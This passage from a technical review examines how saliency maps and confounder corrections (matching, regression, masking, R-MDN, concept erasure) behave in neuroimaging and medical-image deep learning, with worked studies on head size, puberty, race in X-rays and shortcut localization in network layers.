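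A corrected target therefore has little association with head size or age, so a network gains little by using either as a shortcut. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that they removed confounding deliberately, and they warn that with real clinical data, a sound method may accurately show what the network learned and still misrepresent the biology.

The artificial diseases and the lesions are spread over the brain, but they don't fill this gap because they are distributed *signals*. Each place they occupy helps to define the target, so a map should highlight all of them. A distributed *confounder* also occupies many places that predict the target in the sample, but the investigator doesn't want them in the map. SmoothGrad might find every lesion in a scan and, for the same reason, highlight every region that a network uses to estimate age. Finding all the lesions is therefore little evidence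 that a map can separate a signal from a confounder.

The uncorrected measures would have been closer to the HIV study. Siegel and colleagues trained networks on them, with R² between 0.52 and 0.99, but only to compare performance. Maps from these networks would have reintroduced the original problem.

### Is the rest of the brain a suppressor?

Scores outside the structure are not necessarily errors, though Siegel and colleagues mainly argue that they are, because the masked scans contained almost no information about the target. The rest of the brain may still be a suppressor, like the sensor that recorded only the heartbeat. The corrected volume of the hippocampus is its raw volume minus the part that other structures predict, so a network can do well by measuring the hippocampus and subtracting an estimate of the shared part from elsewhere in the scan.

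Suppose the components explain 40% of the variance in raw volume. A network that measured only the raw volume, and did so perfectly, would reach an R² of 0.60 for the corrected volume. A network that also perfectly estimated the part explained by the components would reach 1. Without the hippocampus, R² would be zero for both, so the masking experiment can't distinguish these networks. It shows where the signal is, but a network that is given the whole scan may also use other regions.

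In the study's supplement, Siegel and colleagues accept that corrected measures create suppressors, which could plausibly explain scores outside the structure. They reply that in biomedical work, maps should prioritize regions directly related to the target. This again applies the standard of statistical association, and Haufe and colleagues describe benchmarks with known associations as a way to test methods against it.

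SmoothGrad showed surprisingly little in the rest of the brain. The networks may hardly have used it, or their dependence on it may have been spread too thinly to show up, because the researchers kept only the scores above each map's 99th percentile. The same cutoff would raise the relevance mass accuracy of the hundred-channel decoder's map from 50% to 100%. That map's 99 faint channels wouldn't count as false positives even without the cutoff.

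Siegel and colleagues tried lower thresholds, as well as no threshold, and chose the 99th percentile because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. This threshold also makes the maps easier to read, but it would remove the kind of faint, widespread trace that a distributed nuisance variable leaves. The false positive rate also excludes anything within 2 cm of the structure. The caudate borders the lateral ventricle, so a map of the caudate could highlight much of the ventricle without raising the false positive rate.

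LRP's errors are harder to explain by suppressor variables. Its high scores outside the structure often exceeded almost all of its scores near the structure, and SmoothGrad didn't show comparable peaks in the same networks. If small changes in the ventricles had strongly affected the predictions, the gradient should have been large there.

### Lesions added to real scans

Adding a signal to the scans gives more control over its location, but doesn't remove the ambiguity about suppressors. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added three to five artificial lesions to each two-dimensional brain slice from about a thousand healthy young adults. The network had to classify the slices by whether their lesions were round or irregular. The researchers multiplied the lesions with the tissue underneath,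 so a network could use background pixels to subtract the anatomy and detect the shapes more clearly.

They scored each map by the share of its n brightest pixels that lay in the lesions, where n is the number of lesion pixels in that image. Even among 2,371 images that all the networks classified correctly, every method's scores ranged from very good to very poor, so a correct prediction for a person did not guarantee an accurate map. As in XAI-TRIS, some low scores may reflect suppressors rather than errors.

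The networks' earlier training also affected their maps. Some networks had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs and others to recognise sex from brain slices, before Oliveira and colleagues retrained some or all of their layers on the lesions. The networks first trained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately, but among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brains had better maps. Sex is a nuisance variable in this task, and features learned for recognising it evidently didn't stop the maps from highlighting lesions. The study gives no reason to expect that they would, because the researchers placed the lesions at random, so predicting sex couldn't help a network classify them.

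An earlier study by an overlapping group, *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and colleagues, 2021), isolated the effect of the background by putting identical lesions on artificial noise and on brain slices. The plain gradient did relatively well on both. PatternNet did better on noise, while one form of LRP did better on brains. But even the gradient maps sometimes showed lesions in images that had none, mostly when the background was a brain.

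Siegel and colleagues object to inserted lesions because the network learns to detect an artificial pattern, and saliency methods that find this pattern may fail on real anatomy. Oliveira and colleagues prefer synthetic lesions to expert annotations because experts can overlook a real signal or be misled by a confounder. Both objections are fair. Neither the corrected measures nor the inserted lesions include a nuisance that predicts the target.

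### A planted confounder in simulated brains

SimBA, a tool for simulating brain scans, can produce scans in which the signal's location is known. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, used it to create 2,002 scans by deforming a standard brain. Every simulated person had their own overall brain shape. The "disease" was a change in the shape of the left insula. The planted bias was a second change, either in the nearby left putamen or in the more distant right postcentral gyrus. It appeared in 70% of the patients but only 30% of the healthy people. A third version of the dataset contained the same simulated people without the bias.

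The networks used the planted cue. The gap in disease detection rates between people with and without the cue was wider than in networks trained without it, by 22 percentage points when the cue was near the insula and by 17 when it was far away. Healthy people with the cue were also more likely to get a false diagnosis.

Stanley and colleagues scored saliency by computing SmoothGrad maps for patients with the cue and measuring the relative intensity of each region. Both the insula and the biased region were bright, and the biased region scored higher than it did in networks trained on unbiased scans. That comparison alone is ambiguous because the unbiased scans didn't contain the cue. But the researchers also retrained the networks with reweighing, which gives more weight to the rarer combinations, such as patients without the cue, until cue and disease are no longer associated. The gaps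 in detection almost vanished, and the saliency of the biased region fell close to its level in the unbiased networks, although the cue was still in the scans.

This is a better result for saliency maps than the watermark experiments, in which balanced and confounded networks had nearly the same maps. Part of the difference may be because SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by pixel values and a change of shape has no bright pixels to inflate the scores. The maps were also averaged over ten images and the scores over five networks, so one map from one network might be much less informative.

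Another attempt to remove the bias, called unlearning, trained the internal features until a classifier using them could identify which scans contained the cue no better than chance. Yet for the nearby cue, the excess gap in detection shrank only from 22 to 12 points, and saliency in the biased region stayed elevated. Both the map and the performance test indicated that the networks still used a cue the classifier couldn't detect.

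So far, the confounder has had its own location, separate from the disease. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, describes SimBA's biases as limited to local deformations and simulated intensity artifacts. Stanley and colleagues write that the tool can also vary the distribution of overall brain shape, but in their experiments they deliberately kept this distribution similar in patients and healthy people. Overall shape was therefore a distributed nuisance but not a confounder. Making it differ between the groups would provide the missing case of a distributed confounder. Because the brains are simulated, researchers could then change a brain's overall shape without changing the disease, measure how much the prediction changed, and compare that with the saliency map.

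## Brain studies that correct for age, puberty and head size

Head size affects the whole brain in real scans, and it confounds sex classification because men's heads are larger than women's on average. In *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI*, Ebel, Domin and colleagues (2023) measured intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, in 3,298 German adults. Classifying everyone below 1,530 ml as a woman and everyone else as a man was correct for 82% of them. A network trained to recognise sex from brain scans can therefore do well by estimating head size, although the neuroscientists who train it usually want to know how men's and women's brains differ apart from size.

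Nobody knows the true map of those differences, so researchers can check a correction only indirectly. They can test whether the corrected network's predictions still vary with head size, and whether the regions on its map recur in other people and under other corrections.

### A network trained without a correction

Dibaji, Ospel and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in brain MRI using deep learning toward fairer healthcare outcomes*, left head size in the data because they worried that correcting for it would distort small structures. They rotated and shifted 2,110 scans into a common position without resizing them. Their network classified 87% of the 211 test scans correctly, not much better than the simple threshold did in the German sample.

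The model's errors closely followed head size. In the third of the test group with the smallest heads, it correctly identified the sex of 98% of the women and 33% of the men. In the third with the largest heads, it was correct for 30% of the women and 98% of the men. The low percentages are imprecise because they come from only nine men and ten women, but the pattern is clear. Overall accuracy barely differed between the thirds, because almost everyone in the smallest-headed third was a woman and almost everyone in the largest-headed third was a man.

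Dibaji and colleagues then asked whether the saliency map also reflected head size. They averaged gradient maps over correctly classified people, first for the whole test set and then for 49 men and 49 women from the range where the sexes' head sizes overlap most. The two averaged maps had a rank correlation of 0.99. The researchers took this correlation and the more balanced errors in the overlap range as a sign that the network had found features other than size.

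The correlation is weak evidence for this, because both maps come from the same network. A linear model would produce identical maps whatever it relied on, since its gradient is the same weights for everyone. Choosing people of similar head size changes whose maps are averaged but not what the network has learned. The average maps for men and women also correlated at 0.99, so the maps hardly varied between groups. A better comparison would be with maps from a second network, trained only on men and women of similar head size.

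A radiologist on the team also reviewed the map. Some of its bright regions, such as the temporal cortex and the cerebellum, matched earlier reports of sex differences, while others, such as the optic chiasm, seemed to be new. The agreement is less reassuring because the earlier findings depended on the method used to correct for head size.

### Scaling every head to the same size

The simplest correction is to stretch or shrink every scan until all the heads are the same size. Adeli and colleagues did this with their 8,144 children aged 9 and 10, using affine registration, which can shift, rotate, scale and shear a scan to fit a template. Afterwards, the average volume of the upper part of the brain was 1,341.5 cm³ in girls and 1,342.0 cm³ in boys. The network classified the sex of 89.6% of the children correctly.

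Equal volume doesn't remove every trace of head size, because the parts of the brain don't grow in proportion to the whole. Suppose a region's volume V depends on total volume T as

V = k · T^b

with b = 0.8. In a head that is 12% larger, this region is only 9.5% larger. Scaling both heads to the same size leaves it 2.2% *smaller* in the person with the larger head. That is a small difference beside the ordinary variation between people, but a network can combine many such traces into a good estimate of the original head size.

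Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*, found this reversal in 444 women and 444 men. Without a correction, men had more grey matter in all 116 regions. After scaling, women had more in 104 of the 107 regions that differed significantly. Ninety regions still varied with head size, most in the opposite direction from before. Dividing each region by total volume left 77 regions that varied with head size. Estimating the exponent b for each region removed the relationship, as did subtracting the volume that a linear regression predicts from head size. With either of these two methods, 50 regions differed between the sexes, about half in each direction, and all the differences were small.

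The choice of correction can reverse the sex difference in the right hippocampus. Averaged over two samples of adults, it was 0.80 standard deviations larger in women after scaling, but 0.12 larger in men after the correction with exponents. Adeli and colleagues reported a larger hippocampus in girls after scaling. The adult result doesn't refute theirs, because they studied children, but their finding could partly reflect head size.

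Researchers have tested the correction methods against groups of men and women matched for head size. Pintzka, Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Marked effects of intracranial volume correction methods on sex differences*, used a matched group of 304 people from a sample of 966. Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2019), in *Sex differences in gray matter volume*, also used matched groups, and the regression and exponent methods came much closer than scaling to the results from those groups. Head size is still a problem in *Regional Brain Volume Variation Across Adulthood* (2026), where 14 of 19 regions switch from larger in one sex to larger in the other once the analysis adjusts for it.

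Adeli and colleagues measured 87.3% accuracy for 2,464 boys and 2,464 girls matched on head size, so head size can't explain most of the network's success. But the saliency maps came from a network trained on all 8,144 children. They masked out features linked to age, puberty and socioeconomic status but didn't test for links to head size, so any trace of head size that survived registration could still affect the maps.

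Even more thorough processing can leave a trace of brain size. Ebel and colleagues warped every brain to a common shape, recorded how much tissue each voxel had contained, and standardised the values so that every scan had the same mean and spread. Their logistic regression still gave larger brains a lower score for "woman", with a correlation between brain size and score of −0.35 among women and −0.31 among men.

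### Matching before training

If the training set contains equally many men and women at every head size, head size alone doesn't help a network predict sex. Ebel and colleagues grouped people by head size in steps of 10 ml and discarded the surplus of one sex in each group, which left 1,166 of the 3,298 people. Logistic regression classified 92.7% of this matched sample correctly, compared with 92.2% for an unmatched random sample of the same size. The score's correlation with head size fell to 0.07 among women and 0.16 among men, and larger brains were now scored as slightly more female.

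So the unmatched model had used head size without becoming more accurate. Comparing accuracies would not have revealed this, but the use of head size could still have affected a saliency map.

To find out which regions mattered, Ebel and colleagues trained new models on one region at a time, much as Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend. The table shows how well some of these models ranked women above men in the matched group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

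| Part of the brain in the scan | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Cerebellum only | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Thalamus only | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Occipital lobe only | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Fusiform gyri only | 0.75 | 0.66 |

They also did the reverse, hiding one region and training on the rest. Hiding any single region, even the cerebellum, made almost no difference. The results were much the same without matching, so matching changed the model's dependence on head size far more than it changed the ranking of regions.

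Sex differences are themselves spread across the brain, and many different sets of regions are enough to identify a person's sex. One network's saliency map is therefore unlikely to show every region where the sexes differ.

Matching on head size, like matching on age, can turn it from a confounder into a suppressor, so a faithful saliency map may still highlight tissue that the network uses only to estimate head size.

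Matching discards people. *Confounds in neuroimaging* (2022) points out that this reduces statistical power and narrows the range of people the model trains on. The men who remain have fairly small heads for men, and the women have fairly large heads for women. A saliency map from a network trained on this sample describes the differences between these men and women, who may not be typical of their sex.

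In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte tried to predict sex from the brain scans of 217 people and discarded participants until brain size and sex were almost unrelated. In one type of scan this left 117 people, yet accuracy often rose. The discarded people were harder to classify from their scans than those who remained. In a simulation chosen to make the effect clear, the classifier was wrong about 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the retained ones. Accuracy in a group matched this way can therefore exaggerate how well a model would do with everyone else.

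### Regression before training

Regression keeps every participant in the sample. For each voxel, it estimates how the value changes with head size and subtracts the predicted part. In *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias*, Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues (2023) compared regression with matching. They trained support vector machine classifiers on grey-matter volumes and tested them on two held-out groups. One group had the usual difference in head size between the sexes, and the other was matched for head size.

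| Training | Accuracy, usual head sizes | Accuracy, matched head sizes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96.9% | 79.2% |
| Regression | 61.8% | 73.0% |
| Matching | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Matching and regression | 85.7% | 92.6% |

The uncorrected classifier loses 18 points when head size stops being informative. The classifier trained on matched people does well in both groups, and its errors show no significant relationship with head size. It does 6 points better on matched people, as Snoek and colleagues would predict, but the gap may also arise because the other group contains head sizes that were rare or absent in its training data.

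Regression did much worse, and some algebra shows one reason. Let s be sex and n head size, both with variance 1 and with correlation ρ, and let a voxel's value be

x = a·s + b·n + noise

A regression of x on head size alone has the slope b + aρ. It includes aρ because men have larger heads, so head size partly stands in for sex. Subtracting the prediction leaves

a·(s − ρn) + noise

Correcting for head size removes its real effect, b·n, but also removes part of the sex difference. In the scans used by Snoek and colleagues, ρ was about 0.6, and at that value the correction removes 36% of the signal's variance, even in a voxel that head size doesn't itself affect (b = 0). Combining thousands of voxels doesn't recover the lost part, because it is the same in all of them.

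The remainder also falls as n rises, so among people of the same sex, those with larger heads now look more female. Wiersch and colleagues no longer found the original bias after regression, but their tests show a significant bias in the opposite direction. In the group with the usual head sizes, within each sex, the people classified as women had larger heads than those classified as men. A saliency map from this classifier would reflect the reversed bias.

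This can't be the whole explanation. In the simplified model, a classifier that is right for 93% of matched people would still, after regression, be right for about 78% of people with the usual head sizes, not 62%. The way Wiersch and colleagues' classifier combined the voxels may have added to the loss of accuracy.

Other studies have had similar results. In the 2020 study by Sanchis-Segura and colleagues, twelve types of classifier averaged more than 80% accuracy without a correction and about 60% after either method that removed the relationship with head size. They concluded that size accounts for most of the difference between men's and women's grey-matter volumes. The high accuracy in matched groups suggests that this conclusion overstates the role of size, at least for voxel data. Their classifiers used only 116 regional volumes, and estimating the corrections from men and women together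 could also have removed some of the sex difference.

The timing of the regression can also introduce bias. When Snoek and colleagues corrected the data from all 217 people before dividing them into training and test sets, accuracy sometimes fell significantly below chance. Correcting the whole sample pushes each voxel's overall correlation with sex towards zero. If a voxel correlates positively with sex in the training set, it therefore tends to correlate negatively in the test set, and the classifier learns the wrong rule. In simulated data without any signal, accuracy fell as low as 0%. Estimating the regression from the training set alone and applying the same coefficients to the test set solved this problem, but it doesn't restore the part of the sex difference that head size predicts.

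### Masking after training

Adeli and colleagues argued for correcting after training, because a network can still learn from any confounding that remains after its data are corrected. They masked features associated with age, puberty or socioeconomic status, using the same partial back-propagation as the HIV study. The original map highlighted parts of the temporal lobes, deep brain structures, the cerebellum and nearby white matter. The masked map was more concentrated, mainly in the deep structures and the cerebellum.

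Two of the three variables, age and socioeconomic status, were probably not confounders. The boys were on average 0.03 years (about eleven days) older than the girls. This difference was statistically significant, but age would hardly help predict a child's sex. Socioeconomic status didn't differ significantly between the sexes in the study's table. Because the sample was so large, a feature that varied even slightly with either variable could still be removed from the map. Masking these features probably removed much more information about sex than confounding.

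Puberty is a more serious candidate. Girls averaged 2.0 on the pubertal scale and boys 1.3. Misclassified boys were further into puberty than other boys, and misclassified girls were less far into it than other girls, as one would expect if the network treated signs of puberty as signs of being a girl. Adeli and colleagues reply that accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 90.1% among children at the same stage. That rules out a heavy dependence on puberty, but a mild one could go unnoticed, because better recognition of one sex would largely offset worse recognition of the other.

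The masked map is more concentrated, but that doesn't settle whether it is better. Adeli and colleagues scaled each map separately and displayed only values above 0.1, and they warn that values aren't comparable between maps. A region can disappear from a map because another region's peak has become relatively higher. A useful control would be to mask the same number of features at random, many times. If the random masks produced equally concentrated maps, the extra concentration would have little to do with puberty.

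A map made only from the features linked to puberty was brightest in the cerebellum, and Adeli and colleagues suggest that puberty may affect how the cerebellum develops. They note that this is hard to test at age 9 or 10, because about 73% of the children were in the first two stages of puberty. Later scans of the same children would be a much better test, because the children would differ more in pubertal development.

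### Correction during training

Correcting for a confounder during training changes what the network learns as well as what the map shows. In adversarial training, which CF-Net used on the HIV scans, the encoder is trained to produce features that make the confounder hard for a second network to predict. Shah and colleagues instead extended the regression in Metadata Normalization to create Recursive Metadata Normalization (R-MDN). Because this regression includes the true label, the confounder's coefficient no longer has to account for the effect of sex, as it mistakenly did in the voxel regression above.

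"Recursive" refers to how the method estimates the coefficients. Write z for the value of an internal feature and u for one child's pair of values, the confounder and the label. The least-squares coefficients are R⁻¹Q, where R is the sum of u·uᵀ over all the children seen so far and Q is the sum of z·u. When a new child arrives, R-MDN updates the inverse directly:

R⁻¹ − (R⁻¹u·uᵀR⁻¹) / (1 + uᵀR⁻¹u)

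The layer therefore doesn't need a large batch of children to estimate the coefficients. But Q still contains features that earlier versions of the network computed, so the coefficients are approximate. Shah and colleagues report that the approximation works well in practice.

Their comparison on children's scans also covered other kinds of correction. The scans came from the same research programme that Adeli and colleagues had used. The last two columns of the table show how strongly the internal features depended on pubertal stage, again measured by squared distance correlation.

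| Correction for puberty | Accuracy | Dependence, boys | Dependence, girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Regression on voxels before training | 84.9% | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Adversarial training (BR-Net) | 81.6% | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Penalty during training (P-MDN) | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| R-MDN | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Regression on the voxels lowered accuracy without making the internal features less dependent on puberty. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than 5 points and reduced the dependence only for girls. The dependence was lowest with the penalty method for boys and with R-MDN for girls. R-MDN also reduced the difference in accuracy between the sexes from 2.9 points to 0.2.

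Shah and colleagues also tested R-MDN on a network that distinguished Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment and normal cognition, with age and sex as confounders. Among the Alzheimer's patients, dependence on the confounders fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Even with a diagnostic label, the regression may still remove some of the signal related to disease. If older patients tend to be more severely ill, the label doesn't capture that difference, and the regression attributes it to age.

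### What happened to the cerebellum

When Shah and colleagues applied their method, R-MDN, the cerebellum dropped out of the ten most relevant regions. They count this as support for the method because Adeli and colleagues had found that puberty affected the cerebellum more than any other region. But that earlier finding also came from a saliency map, for children in the same research programme, and three of the researchers worked on both studies. The two corrections also disagree, since four parts of the cerebellum stayed in the top ten after masking.

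There is also independent evidence that the cerebellum differs between the sexes. In the adults whom Ebel and colleagues matched for head size, it was almost as informative about sex as the whole brain. Those adults had all been through puberty, so differences in pubertal stage can't explain the result, although the sex differences may have developed during puberty. R-MDN may therefore have removed a real sex difference along with the confounding.

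The small drop in accuracy doesn't exclude this. If sex is as easy to recognise from the rest of the brain in children as it was in the adults, a network can do without the cerebellum and lose little accuracy. It might also stop relying on the cerebellum by chance, since retraining alone can change what a network learns. In *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks*, Leming and Suckling (2021) trained 300 networks on maps of the connections between brain regions, each on a different sample in which men and women had similar ages, head movements and intracranial volumes. They combined the results because a saliency map from a single network can be spurious. Training a similar set of networks with and without the correction would show whether the cerebellum consistently drops out of the saliency maps.

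Even a consistent change would not settle whether to correct for puberty, because which regions belong on the map can depend on the question being asked. Girls are further into puberty at age ten partly because they are girls, so puberty is one of the ways sex affects the brain. A study of how ten-year-old girls' brains differ from boys' should therefore leave the effect of puberty in. Removing it makes sense when comparing children at the same stage of development, but that means comparing girls with boys who have developed unusually early.

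Researchers could test the narrower question directly by matching boys and girls on pubertal stage and training a network on the cerebellum alone. If the network recognised sex well in new children matched in the same way, differences in pubertal stage couldn't explain its accuracy, and the cerebellum's absence from the corrected map would no longer be evidence that the correction worked.

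## Where networks encode nuisance information

The corrections for puberty and head size mostly act in one place, either on the scans before training or on the features of a single layer. They may therefore miss a nuisance variable that other parts of the network also encode. Researchers have used X-rays, simulated brains, photographs and text to study how widely such information spreads through networks.

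### Race in chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. One common architecture achieved an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 on unseen X-rays from the same collections (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

They then tried to find where in the image the information was. Removing any one cell of a 3 × 3 grid made little difference, and in most cases a single cell was almost as informative as the whole image. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels still gave an AUC above 0.95, and even 4 × 4 pixels gave better results than chance. After a filter removed everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team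 could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the networks still recognised race. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72.

So information about race is spread across the image, although a few regions contain little of it. When the researchers hid the regions that saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The highlighted regions mattered to the network, but many other regions also contained information about race.

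Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to detect race, so their results show that X-rays contain information about race. They don't show that a network trained to detect pneumonia encodes that information, let alone uses it. The researchers suspect that disease classifiers use it, because earlier studies had found unequal performance across racial groups, but they didn't test this.

It is also unclear what the networks were detecting. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65. In contrast, the networks in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less well and did worse at other institutions. Their predictions of race seemed to depend on known confounders. A nuisance variable that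 appears to fill an image may be several variables that differ between the groups, each with its own location.

### Layers that encode and layers that matter

*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) examined the layers of a disease classifier using synthetic brain scans with planted disease and bias effects. Stanley and colleagues generate scans of this kind with deformations modelled on differences between real brains, which keeps each planted change within the range of normal anatomy. The classifier encoded both shape and intensity biases throughout its layers, but stronger encoding of a bias didn't necessarily mean that the classifier used it as a shortcut. When the scans contained several biases, intensity biases affected shortcut learning more than shape biases did.

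*Representation Biases* gives a reason to expect this mismatch. Networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending for instance on how complex a feature is or how often it occurs in the data. The variance a feature accounts for in a layer is therefore an unreliable guide to its importance. Overall brightness, a simple feature, could account for most of a layer's variance even if the output hardly depended on it.

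To measure what a network uses, researchers have to change what a layer contributes and observe the effect on performance. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, did this by training different parts of a network on different data. The cues were a handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, the land or water background behind birds (the Waterbirds dataset), and gender in celebrity portraits classified by hair colour (CelebA). Each dataset had a clean version, in which the cue was unrelated to the class, and a skewed version, in which it matched the class in about 127 of every 128 images, or 15 of every 16 in a milder setting. The clean CIFAR-10 photographs also had digits in the corner, so a network trained on them is a balanced model.

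Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four architectures (VGG-11, ResNet-18, DeiT-Ti and ConvNeXt-T) each into six blocks of layers. They trained two copies of a network in parallel from the same starting weights, one on clean images and the other on skewed versions of the same images. After every training step, they overwrote some of the second copy's blocks with the clean copy's weights, so only its other blocks learned from the skewed images. Those blocks could adapt gradually to the clean ones. The researchers also did the reverse, training some blocks of a skewed network on clean images.

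Write E(C, S) for the error on clean test images when the early blocks learned from clean data and the late blocks from skewed data. The extra error of a fully skewed network can be split in two ways:

E(S, S) − E(C, C) = [E(S, S) − E(C, S)] + [E(C, S) − E(C, C)]

E(S, S) − E(C, C) = [E(S, S) − E(S, C)] + [E(S, C) − E(C, C)]

In the upper line, E(S, S) − E(C, S) is the early blocks' *encoding* of the shortcut, which is large if the late blocks rely much less on the shortcut when the early blocks are clean. In the lower line, E(S, C) − E(C, C) is *forgetting*, the error that remains even when the late blocks learn from clean images, because the skewed early blocks no longer supply good features of the object. Moving the boundary between early and late blocks one block at a time gives each block's share.

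With the more visible digits, a ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of the clean test images after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training. The table splits this 21-point increase among the six blocks.

| ResNet-18, digit in the corner | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the shortcut | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
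| Forgetting the object | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |

Encoding came before forgetting in all the datasets and architectures. With the stronger skew, the last block accounted for 67 to 88% of the forgetting. Tsoy and Konstantinov's claim that encoding happens mainly in shallow layers is only loosely true, since 59 to 65% of the encoding of the gender shortcut came from the fifth of the six blocks.

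The first five blocks of the ResNet-18 account for only 24% of the forgetting. If those blocks were trained on skewed images and only the last layer on clean ones, the error would therefore be about 9%, much closer to 4.3% than to 25.3%. The network still encoded the objects well but had stopped using much of that information. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that networks tend to prefer a cue that is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features, and a clear digit in a fixed corner is probably both.

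Several blocks of the ResNet-18 contributed to the shortcut. Keeping only the fifth block clean prevented 66% of the extra error, and keeping only the fourth clean prevented 46%. Adding up the effects of single blocks gives a poor account of the whole network. The six blocks' separate contributions to encoding total 144%, because keeping any one of several blocks clean can obstruct the same shortcut. Their separate contributions to forgetting total only 11%, because five clean blocks can largely compensate for one skewed block.

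The location of the encoding also varied, and the dataset and architecture explained more than 80% of that variation. A correction designed for one layer of one network may therefore target the wrong layer in another. The block measurements helped predict where freezing blocks or changing their learning rate would reduce reliance on the shortcut.

"Encoding" here has a narrower meaning than in probing studies. Tsoy and Konstantinov measure how much the later blocks come to rely on the digit because of skewed training in the early blocks. A probe, by contrast, might find the digit in an early block of the clean network too, since the clean images also contain digits. Tsoy and Konstantinov did not test a cue that changes the whole image, such as brightness or head size; the bird backgrounds are the closest to one.

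### How many directions hold a variable?

Concept erasure removes directions, which are weighted combinations of units, from a layer's feature space until a linear probe can no longer detect a variable. The number of directions removed could serve as a measure of how widely the variable is spread within that layer.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that, for any convex loss, such as the logistic loss, no linear probe can improve on a constant guess if and only if the average feature vector is the same in every group. The "if" part follows from convexity, because a linear probe's average loss on a group is at least as large as its loss at the group's average feature vector. If all groups have the same average, the probe's output there is also the same for every group, and always guessing that output does at least as well as the probe.

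The method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. Let f be a layer's features, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let c contain each feature's covariance with the nuisance variable. For a nuisance with two values, such as being over sixty or not, the formula reduces to

r(f) = f − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(f − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

LEACE uses the best linear decoder for the nuisance, whose weights are Σ⁻¹c, and the decoder's pattern, c, both of which appeared in the linear models. It estimates the nuisance with the decoder, then subtracts that estimate from the features along the pattern. The formula also works for a continuous variable such as age, provided the probe uses squared error.

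The five hundred units each follow age weakly, with their own noise. If they all follow it equally, the formula subtracts the average of all the units from each one. This removes all of the age signal and leaves only noise, but it takes away only one of the layer's five hundred dimensions, because the signal lies along a single direction even though every unit carries it. Rotating the axes so that one of them lay along that direction would have put the whole signal in a single unit. The number of units that carry a variable therefore depends partly on which axes the network uses, as in the network whose disease and age features were rotated by 45 degrees, while the number of directions stays the same when the axes rotate.

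The number of directions LEACE has to remove is a poor measure of how widely a variable is spread through a representation. It is never more than one for a yes-or-no variable, or k − 1 for a variable with k categories. The number reflects how finely the investigator has divided the variable, regardless of how many units carry it.

Methods older than LEACE delete many more dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, removes the directions of its weights, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until probes fail. To remove 18 parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from a layer of the language model BERT, INLP ran for twenty rounds and deleted 360 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while LEACE needed to delete only 17. Even after INLP's twenty rounds, a probe did better than always guessing the most common category.

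Two features are enough to explain the difference. Let g be age and h some useful quantity unrelated to it, both with variance 1:

f₁ = g + h

f₂ = h

The best decoder for age is f₁ − f₂. INLP removes that direction, leaving the orthogonal direction f₁ + f₂, which equals g + 2h and still correlates with age at 0.45. A second round removes this direction too, and h is lost. LEACE subtracts the decoder's estimate from f₁ only, because f₂ doesn't covary with age. Both features then equal h. INLP removes two directions because it removes the decoder's weights instead of the pattern, so the count is not evidence that age was spread over two directions.

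### What a linear eraser leaves behind

A variable can also affect features without changing their averages. Suppose a feature averages zero in both younger and older people but varies more among the older ones. LEACE then has nothing to remove, but a nonlinear probe can predict age from the feature's square. The network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could use this information too. *LEACE* cites attempts at nonlinear erasure using kernels, which measure similarity between feature vectors, and notes that an eraser fitted for one kernel works poorly against others. It conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

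Even the guarantee against linear probes applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, when the signal is strong, the squared difference between group averages that remains in new data grows with the ratio of features to people. This could be a serious problem for brain studies. The HIV classifier, for example, had 4,096 features for 345 people.

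Linear erasure has a more basic problem when the nuisance variable is also a confounder. He et al. studied features that image models had computed from 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without.

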